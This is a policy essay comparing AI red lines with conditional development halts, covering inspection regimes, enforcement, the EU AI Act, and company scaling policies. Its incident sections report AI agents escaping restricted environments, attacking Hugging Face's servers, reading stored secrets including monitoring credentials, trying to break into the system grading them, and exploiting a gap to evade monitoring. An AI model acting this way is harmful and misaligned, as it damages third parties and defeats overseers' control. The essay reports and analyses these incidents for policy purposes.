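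The inspectorate's record is still much better than a treaty without inspections could achieve, but it depends on having physical things to inspect. Large stocks of chemical weapons fill bunkers, and destroying them takes an industrial plant. Big training runs can be inspected too, because they need many chips in places that somebody can visit. A model's ability to help with weapons is harder to inspect, much like the Soviet biological programme, which hid much of its forbidden work behind civilian research. If states adopted the red line on weapons development without inspections, the result would probably resemble the biological weapons convention. It would still be worth having, because it would make the forbidden conduct shameful and open to prosecution at home, but it would not stop a determined government.

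The OPCW has begun to list ways AI might help people misuse chemistry, in a March 2026 report that the organisers suggest as a basis for red lines. Its inspectors could plausibly look for chemicals that a model had helped someone make, but they have no comparable way to inspect the model itself.

### The proposed inspection body

The organisers suggest that an impartial international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could write standard auditing procedures and verify that any company's or country's systems comply. They want a future treaty to appoint an independent body to oversee it, but their website gives little detail about what inspectors would examine.

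The IAEA is a good model for checking limits on things that can be counted. Its inspectors check a state's declared stocks of nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the agency uses, replacing uranium with chips. But enriched uranium has few uses, so making too much of it is suspicious in itself, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a weapons model. An IAEA for AI would be much better suited to checking a limit on training runs than to checking most of the campaign's red lines, although the campaign proposes it for the red lines.

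Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared but missed its secret nuclear weapons programme. States later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them. An AI body would need such powers from the beginning, because a red line on models would do little if inspectors saw only the models that governments chose to show them.

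It would also need access to the countries that matter most. The nuclear treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's inspections, but the five recognised nuclear powers only admit inspectors to civilian sites of their choosing. A similar bargain for AI would exempt the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, and leave inspectors to visit countries with little to hide. This seems the most serious weakness in the analogy. Negotiators could partly make up for it with a rule that treats refusing an inspection as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. (The IAEA refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and leaves the penalties to them.)

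The organisers recommend the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes, which links government bodies such as Britain's AISI, for the technical work. No other public organisation has a comparable number of people who can test frontier models. But China was not among the network's ten founding members, and each institute answers to its own government, which makes the institutes less suitable as inspectors. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a state's activities themselves, from indirect verification, in which they rely on a national body. They expect states to prefer indirect verification for themselves and direct verification for their rivals. The US government would presumably not accept a Chinese institute's certificate for a Chinese model, however competent the institute was.

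The network could contribute tests more easily than certificates. Inspectors need to keep some test questions secret, because a state that knew them all could train its model to pass. But the state under inspection will want to know that a secret test measures hacking ability and isn't designed to steal information about the model. Harack and colleagues propose publishing a set of open tests that each side could compare with the other's secret ones. The institutes could write those open tests now, before any treaty exists, and Chinese researchers could try them without any agreement on who may inspect whom.

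## What happens when a line is crossed

Inspectors who find a breach need someone with the power to respond. The call's organisers have given more detail about who might respond than about what the response would be.

### The proposed chain of enforcement

The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, suggests three levels of enforcement. States would sign a binding treaty, so that a company could not escape the rules by moving to a laxer country. Each government would write the treaty into its own law and impose "severe penalties" on violators. An international technical body would check compliance.

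If a company in Lyon released an agent that broke the line on cyberattacks, a French regulator could withdraw its licence and a French court could fine it. The plan works less well if the French government itself crosses a line or protects a company that has. The technical body could report this, but the organisers do not specify who would receive the report or what they could do about it. Several of the campaign's examples, including the bans on giving AI launch authority and on mass surveillance, mainly restrain governments, so enforcing them at the national level would require a government to punish itself.

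CeSIA treats the response to a breach as a question that researchers still have to answer. Its starting point is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. A developer that follows the code and finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. Beyond that, CeSIA suggests a range of increasingly harsh political measures, from taxes to severe protective actions. For the harshest, it points to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In that paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states might sabotage a rival's AI project with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike its data centres. (Hendrycks also signed the call.)

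Only the responses at the two ends of this range have been described in much detail. Developers already use the code, and strategists have written at length about the attacks, though no state has agreed to accept them. The tax has no rate, and nobody has proposed who would collect it. There are few proposals for responses in the middle of the range, although most breaches between states would presumably call for one. A government that caught a rival retraining a model to help with pathogens would want a response stronger than a tax but much less dangerous than a missile strike, such as a ban on selling the rival chips. Sanctions like that only work if many countries join in, so a treaty would have to settle in advance which breaches oblige its members to act.

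Participants in the London workshop had a more developed idea for companies. The Future Society describes a market in which governments set the acceptable level of risk, licensed private certifiers check the models, and a developer that fails could lose its licence to operate. The participants' example was UL Solutions, which certifies the safety of consumer products. But certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, so someone would have to check the certifiers too. The participants also expected companies to respond to strict lines by threatening to withdraw their services. A small country that suspended a popular developer's licence might hurt its own residents more than the developer.

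Several participants preferred asking courts to interpret the existing biological and chemical weapons conventions as covering AI. That would avoid negotiating a new treaty, but the conventions bind states, so a developer would face a penalty only if national law provided one.

### Prohibitions already in European law

The organisers cite the AI Act as a precedent because it bans some applications outright. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids eight practices:

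- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in such ways;
- social scoring;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
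- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

The bans apply to sellers as well as users, but they are mostly red lines on use because they concern a system's purpose and its effects on people. None sets a capability threshold.

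A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.4 billion. This is much more specific than "severe penalties". It would deter most employers from buying emotion-recognition software, but it might not deter a developer that expected a forbidden system to earn more than the fine.

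The fines became available on 2 August 2025, when many member states had not yet appointed the authorities who would impose them, and no authority announced a fine under Article 5 that year. An older case suggests that fines could also be hard to collect. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of billions of faces from the internet, a practice Article 5 now forbids. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total under privacy law. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch fine unenforceable. A treaty could oblige the company's home country to collect such fines.

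The EU adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, the National Law Review reported in July. The Future Society had noted that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission were investigating AI products that generated sexualised deepfakes of children. Both investigations began in January 2026, under laws on online platforms. So European legislators needed less than a year to add a red line once the harm was visible and almost nobody would defend it. They would probably take longer to act on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

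The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The second exclusion matters for the 2026 incidents because several of them happened during testing.

### What OpenAI stopped

Company thresholds are the closest thing so far to a test of red lines that trigger a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical threshold, but only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. This is a weak condition because a company can specify a safeguard before building it. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which is a stronger condition, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met either one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects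 it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The policy also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, conclude that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

OpenAI stopped work for three reasons in 2026.

| Cause | What OpenAI stopped | How the stop ended |
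|---|---|---|
| Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, some training of models meant for release | OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately and restarted its largest run on 28 August |
| Evidence on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Work resumed as it met the rules; OpenAI was still holding back some small runs on 1 September |
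| An agent's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, but abandoned training of the model involved |

Even the broadest of the summer stops was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The measures still required substantial computing. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored.

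The Critical threshold stopped little of OpenAI's work. For 25 days after OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the threshold. By then it had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, so its policy no longer called for a halt. The policy had always allowed development to continue with safeguards, so OpenAI can say that it followed the rule, but the company chose the safeguards and judged them adequate before it told the public that Astra had crossed the line.

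In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

OpenAI supported its decision with test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, the models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still complied with about one jailbreak request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on further filters to catch those.

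OpenAI then began rolling out a restricted product on 3 September, according to AFP, initially limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned ordinary users to expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks. AISI's finding that Astra often attacked software outside its task came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. A regulator with the same evidence might still have allowed the release, perhaps with tighter limits, but nobody outside OpenAI was required to make that decision.

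A model's behavior, rather than a capability threshold, triggered the widest stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to consult a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused the other work until it had checked the repair and attacked its own systems to look for further gaps.

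The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how its test agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back for safety reasons. So a company can stop valuable work without a law, at least for 11 days or a few weeks. These cases don't show what a company would do if adequate safeguards took two years.

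### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

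This is a serious argument, and the organisers of the call made a similar one when they warned that careful companies fall behind less careful ones. They concluded that governments must bind every company at once, while Anthropic concluded that it should not bind itself alone. But a condition about competitors makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The news site Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*, but this was premature, since OpenAI's stops came a few months later.

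Regulators cannot rely on a company's policy if the company can rewrite it. Participants in London suggested that regulators start by measuring whether companies keep their existing commitments. A regulator who checked Anthropic's commitments in March 2026 would have found no promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Regulators would also have to forbid companies from weakening commitments without permission, which might discourage companies from making ambitious ones.

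### How long two breaches took to come to light

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model that drove the attack was one of several research models that OpenAI had begun training in May and June and never intended to release. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, as reported in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action took place on 9 July, the agents entered the company's live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face counted 17,613 recorded actions.

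Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again for help cancelling passwords and keys it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own system. OpenAI had taken 11 days from the first recovered action to find out what its agents had done.

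Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its own security.

The other breach, on 18 June 2026, took much longer to come to light. It involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, and until then officials had no reason to look for damage or change anything.

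Two cases cannot establish a typical delay, and they probably give too favourable a picture because they leave out breaches that nobody has found. Hugging Face also had its own security team and a very active intruder to notice, while other organisations apparently noticed less. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI, while reviewing its models' activity since July, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

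Legal deadlines for reporting would help only a little. California's law on frontier AI gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July, one day after it understood what had happened, so the delay came before such a deadline would have started.

OpenAI has since shortened the delays under its control. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch that cuts off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the switch fails, every job loses access. These are good measures, but they still depend on someone or something noticing the problem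 first.

### What an outside enforcer would have needed

A regulator who examined only products would never have seen the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and the AI Act's exclusion for testing would have left most of the work outside the Act's bans. An outside enforcer would therefore need a register of large training runs and internal models. OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and its central switch assigns each job a number. A law could give inspectors access to those records. Inspectors would also have to check the assumptions in the safety cases, since the one for the September run relied on a barrier that the agent got past.

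The enforcer would also have needed the right to choose what to investigate, including how far back to look, as an accident investigator normally does. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report was much more than OpenAI had to commission, but the training and the warning signs had begun weeks before that period.

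In a later review of OpenAI's internal safeguards, METR and Redwood found new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An inspector who could return and try the same attacks again would show whether the repairs work.

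Investigators also need suitable tools. Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack but complained that the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A public inspectorate would need standing permission to use unfiltered models, which would make it a target for anyone who wants access to them.

The enforcer would still have to show that a rule covered what happened. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the campaign's red line on cyberattacks did not apply, because the company had released nothing and a platform that hosts AI models is not critical infrastructure. A rule requiring developers to keep agents inside their authorised limits during testing would fit the incident much better, and an inspector could prove a violation from the logs.

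Finally, an outside enforcer would need control over the restart. OpenAI ended its September stop on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not object until training had been running for three weeks. Nuclear operators work under a stricter rule. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's lid, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not allow the plant to restart until March 2004. A two-year stop would hurt an AI developer far more if its competitors could carry on. In September, OpenAI called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). National rules would remove a developer's disadvantage against American competitors, but not against foreign ones.

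## Where red lines and conditional halts differ, and where they coincide

OpenAI's Critical threshold combines both kinds of rule. It marks a forbidden level of ability and requires the company to stop until it has specified safeguards. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would combine them on a larger scale. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

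A government can therefore adopt a red line and a halt together, but the two restrain different things and go wrong in different ways.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares a conditional halt with a red line in its simplest form, a ban that a regulator enforces by showing a breach.

| Point | Simple red line | Conditional halt |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows by default | Everything not on the list | Everything outside the halted class, and nothing inside it |
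| What triggers it | A forbidden act | Work on a system of that class, even if the system shows no sign of danger |
| What it covers | Listed dangers, from systems of any size | All dangers, listed or not, from one class of system |
| How the restriction ends | Only if the parties amend the list | When someone shows that the condition holds |
| Likelier error | Allowing something dangerous | Stopping something safe |

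Unlike a red line, a halt covers dangers that nobody has thought of, but only in the class of systems it names. A university group could train a small model on viral proteins with a tiny fraction of the computing that a leading chatbot needs. A red line on weapons development could apply to that model, but a halt on frontier models would not.

Halts also differ in how they end. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ends once an agency exists and has rules, which could happen before anyone understands AI better. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and public support, which is a much harder condition to meet. A red line has no end condition, which is a drawback if its drafters set it too low. CeSIA's research agenda gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was at first afraid to release in full. According to the agenda, caution was reasonable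 given the evidence at the time, but a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

Which error matters more depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a planned system is dangerous, *D* the harm if a government allows a dangerous system, and *S* the loss if it stops a safe one. Stopping is the better choice when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which means *p* > *S*/(*S* + *D*).

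If a disaster would be ten times as bad as the loss from stopping, the government should stop any system with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. Two people can agree on the chance of danger and still disagree about the rule, because one is thinking of extinction and the other of patients who will die waiting for a medicine. The possibility of irreversible harm favours the halt, since a government can lift a mistaken halt, though it can't give back the lost time.

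### One model under four rules

Suppose a company tests a new office agent on a sealed copy of a customer's network. In 2 of 1,000 runs, the agent tries to log in to a machine it has no permission to use. The observed rate is 0.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.63 per cent. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would make about 2,000 such attempts, and possibly more than 6,000.

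Under a ban on uses, the law forbids people to use AI to break into computers. Nobody has broken this law, because the testers gave the agent ordinary work and the network was their own. The company can therefore release the agent. If a customer later orders it to break into a competitor's server, the customer commits the offence. If the agent does so unprompted, a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who used it for that purpose.

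Under a capability threshold with safeguards, the regulator wants to know whether the agent can break into well-defended systems, and the two attempts are weak evidence about that. Inspectors would run a separate test in which they told the agent to attack. If it failed, the company could release it even though it still made unauthorised attempts. If it succeeded, the company would have to add safeguards, such as a monitor that blocks 95 per cent of unauthorised attempts. About 100 a day would then get past the monitor, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable. At OpenAI in 2026, the company made that decision itself.

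If a behaviour line requires advance proof, the company cannot release the agent, because it has already done the forbidden thing. The company can retrain it and try again, and the outcome depends on what counts as proof. The scientists at IDAIS wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines, and they accepted rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If a regulator accepts evidence that the agent makes an attempt in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, 30,000 clean runs are enough. The company may then release an agent that still makes up to 100 attempts a day, about as many as got past the monitor under the capability threshold. If the regulator requires evidence that the agent will never make an attempt, no number of runs is enough, and the company cannot release this agent or any successor built the same way.

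Under a conditional halt, the test result matters much less than the class of the system. A halt on superintelligence would presumably not cover an office agent, so the company could release it with its flaw. A halt on large training runs might cover it, but then the company would never have trained it and there would be no test result. That halt would also stop a competitor's better-behaved model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new agency would review the office agent after the pause. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, the sponsors' examples of which include unauthorised cyberattacks.

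For this particular agent, then, the strict behaviour line is more restrictive than the halt on superintelligence.

### When a behaviour line amounts to a halt

A strict red line on AI behaviour works as a conditional halt, because it blocks a system until someone proves that the system will never do the forbidden thing. Nobody knows how to prove this for a large language model, so the halt lasts for as long as the developer relies on the model's own good behaviour.

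Unlike a general halt, red lines let the developer prove something about the software around the model instead of the model itself. But each line needs its own proof, and a program that blocks unauthorised connections would not stop the AI from giving useful advice on a nerve agent. A design stays off the market unless it is proven to respect every line, so a list of strict lines is at least as restrictive as the line that is hardest to prove.

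Russell accepted this consequence at the call's launch. The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* reports that he told journalists companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) He compared them to nuclear power developers, saying they did not build plants until they had "some idea" how to stop them exploding. He wanted the industry to choose a different technical path, with safety built in from the beginning, and he wanted outsiders to know that it was doing so.

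For companies, this would amount to a conditional halt on AGI. The nuclear comparison supports a milder rule, though. "Some idea" is much less than proof, and regulators had licensed dozens of American reactors before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. The operators relied on thick containment buildings, spare cooling systems and large margins for error. A regulator who asked AI companies only for equivalent safeguards would allow far more than one who demanded proof in advance, as the organisers do.

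Segerie has gone further than Russell. When habryka pressed him for definite red lines, one of those he offered was that superintelligence "should not be allowed until there is broad scientific consensus" about its safety and controllability, which he borrowed from a letter associated with the Vatican. This is a conditional halt, and it fits poorly with the idea of a red line as a prohibition that holds under any circumstances.

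Another of his suggestions would ban the release of any system with a "non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by experts chosen by an international institution. This has the advantage of covering dangers that nobody has listed, but the experts would need a number for "non-trivial". CeSIA's agenda suggests that, for risks of this size, it would be good to meet at least the one-in-a-billion standard for aircraft systems. Experts have no method for establishing that a frontier model's risk is that low, so they would have to either refuse every model or rely on their own judgement.

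The remaining difference is timing. A behaviour line that applies at release lets a company keep building stronger systems and using them internally, so it would not have covered the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A line that applied to development could have covered it, but the developer would then need to prove something about a system that didn't exist yet. In practice the proof would have to be about the design, which is what Russell means by a different technical path.

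### The case for red lines

Rival states may be able to agree on minimum limits for AI. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. A state gives up little by promising not to release an agent that nobody can switch off, because it has no obvious use for one. A halt would require it to give up AI development that it wants. CeSIA's agenda accordingly asks researchers to identify which AI capabilities rival states fear, using their military doctrine and public statements.

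This is a good argument for the lines that require states to give up the least. The line on self-improvement is different, because a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will want its companies to improve their systems as fast as possible. A line strict enough to restrain the race would lose much of what makes red lines easy to accept. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, even the call as published was unlikely to affect concrete governance, largely because of American opposition.

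Red lines would also let useful work continue. At the launch, Russell dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that anyone who wants AI medical diagnosis must also accept a dangerous AGI. None of the campaign's ten example red lines would stop a hospital from improving a program that reads scans. Neither would a halt on superintelligence, so Russell's point only distinguishes red lines from broader halts, such as the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

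Whether he is right also depends on the benefits in question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He is presumably thinking of general systems far more capable than one that reads scans. If the cures depend on such systems, a strict red line on behaviour would delay them just as a halt would.

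Another advantage of a list is that states can judge each ban separately. Segerie considers some red lines useless or harmful, and his organisation wants researchers to work out the drawbacks of each. States could then drop a bad line and keep the rest. A mistaken halt would stop all the work it covered, including work nobody had objected to.

Judging abilities one at a time has its own weakness, because abilities that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together. An agent that writes persuasive emails is a nuisance, and one that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. An agent that does both for weeks without supervision could talk its way into a hospital's network and shut it down. A negotiator working through a list might approve each ability without considering the combination.

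### The case for a halt

A list of red lines can only include dangers that somebody has thought of. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. The campaign has an example about cyberattacks but none about agents conspiring with each other. Its supporters could add one now. Adding lines after each surprise is a reasonable way to make rules for most technologies, but it fits badly with Segerie's argument that waiting for a major incident would be too late.

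*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a report by the news site Common Dreams (2026), describes a related argument by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They think regulating models case by case will inevitably fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict a model's dangers. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticising a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, but their argument applies equally to any red line that depends on testing individual models. It does not apply to the ban on giving AI launch authority, which requires no test of a model.

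Supporters of a halt still have to say which systems it covers. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's summary does not specify which humans or how many domains, and a prosecutor might argue that products already on sale qualify. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability inspectors could not test by letting a system attempt it.

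Gradual progress is another reason to prefer a halt, though CeSIA uses it to argue for red lines. In its agenda, CeSIA doubts that there will be a sharp change between the models of 2025 and superintelligence. It warns that humanity may pass the point of no return without noticing, so red lines must come before that point. Segerie adds that superintelligence is a blurry idea, so a ban on it also needs an arbitrary boundary.

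He is right, so gradual progress is an equally strong objection to a list of dangerous abilities and to a ban on superintelligence. It supports the kind of halt proposed in 2023, which would have stopped training at the level developers had already reached. A government that halts training there does not need to know where the danger begins, but it forgoes every safe improvement between the present level and the dangerous one, however far apart they are.

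### Whether a line on precursors would be enough

A superintelligence might find a permitted way to reach a goal that a list of narrow bans was meant to block, or it might break the rules. When a reader of the launch post noted that superintelligence was missing from the list, the organisers replied that they rely on the red line on self-improvement to stop its precursors. If inspectors could reliably stop AI from building better AI, they might never have to recognise or control a superintelligence.

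The reader objected that a line against fully autonomous self-improvement would still let companies use AI throughout their research, as long as someone rubber-stamped its decisions. Even a well-defined limit on autonomy, the reader added, might only delay superintelligence. The reader suggested measuring general ability directly, for example by how well an agent runs a small business or manages a software project over a long period, and drawing the line somewhere on that scale.

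This rejoinder seems correct about prevention, because human researchers with more chips and better methods might reach superintelligence without AI leading the work, and so without crossing the line. The reader's alternative would block that route too, but it sets a threshold for general ability, so a developer who reached it would have to stop even if it had built nothing that posed a listed danger. That is much closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than to the campaign's examples.

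A red line on self-improvement could still slow development, depending on the details. In November 2026, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If every model had to wait that long, there could be at most four to six successive generations a year. OpenAI's yardstick for 2024 was one generation in about 20 weeks, or 2.6 a year. The waiting period alone would therefore allow roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times that pace, though the time needed to build each successor would reduce it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

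### What has become of the objections to a pause

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, critics objected that the time would be wasted, that rivals would overtake whoever stopped, that people would lose the benefits of faster progress, and that nobody could enforce it. They also warned of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, since developers would have accumulated chips and better methods. By 2026 some people who had rejected a pause wanted to slow down.

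Amodei has most clearly changed his mind about whether slowing down would waste time. In his September essay he writes that it made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world, deceive people in any significant way or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying the risks of misaligned AI on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models show a great deal about how AI can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He wants to act now because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

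This largely answers the old objection, but the same argument could justify endless delay. If the models of 2026 are better to study than those of 2023, those of 2028 will presumably be better again. Anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why the present models are good enough. Amodei's explanation is that the danger is growing quickly.

The objection about rivals has barely changed. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. Signing commits nobody to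 slowing down, which probably helps explain why so many signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

The letter's signatories also concede the objection about enforcement, since they are asking for tools that don't exist yet. The lack of these tools is a fair reason to build them, but it doesn't suggest that a halt would have been enforceable in 2023 or would be today.

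Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and these two aims conflict. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

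In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take a middle position on the benefits. They warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour, but they think the government should prepare the means to slow it, choosing measures that would have few drawbacks if the fears proved exaggerated. They suggest that with good preparation, AI might advance faster than it does today. This fits the reasoning about errors above, because a way to stop that has few drawbacks is worth having even if the chance of needing it is small. The question of who would decide to stop remains open.

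The risk of a jump in capabilities after a pause has, if anything, grown. If training methods improved eightfold during a two-year halt, developers could train much stronger models once it ended, even without new chips. A halt that also stopped research on training methods would reduce the jump but be harder to verify. Slower continuous progress largely avoids the problem, which is one advantage of Amodei's approach.

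At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Yet the legislation he proposes would give the government authority to block unsafe models and, as Common Dreams describes it, require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A company that could not meet a threshold would have to stop until it could. So he rejects a general halt but accepts conditional halts for individual companies, and the outcome would depend on how demanding the thresholds were.

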